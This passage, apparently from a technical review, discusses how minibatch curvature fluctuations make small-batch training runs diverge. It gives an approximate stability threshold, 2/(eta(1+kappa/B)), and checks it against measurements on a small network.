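The prediction failed at small batch sizes, and with 32 examples per batch some groups of runs diverged. The equations treat the weights as normally distributed around their average, but random changes in curvature from batch to batch multiply the deviations and make extreme runs much more common than under a normal distribution. The method also has to store the full covariance matrix, which has a trillion entries for a million weights.

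Fluctuations in curvature also lower the stability limit. If the curvature along the sharpest direction varies between single examples with a variance of $\kappa$ times its squared average, then for batches of $B$ examples the limit is approximately

$$\frac{2}{\eta\,(1 + \kappa/B)}.$$

With $\kappa = 4$ and $B = 16$, this threshold is 20% below $2/\eta$, in line with the earlier observation that minibatch training keeps the sharpness under the full-batch limit. The formula matched the measured thresholds for seven batch sizes in a network with 545 weights. The variance across runs diverges at the predicted threshold, but a typical run can stay bounded at sharpness values somewhat above $2/\eta$. Schmid and Murray leave open where training settles between these two points. With minibatches, the oscillation also spreads to directions other than the sharpest, so an equation for that direction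 alone cannot give the oscillation's size.
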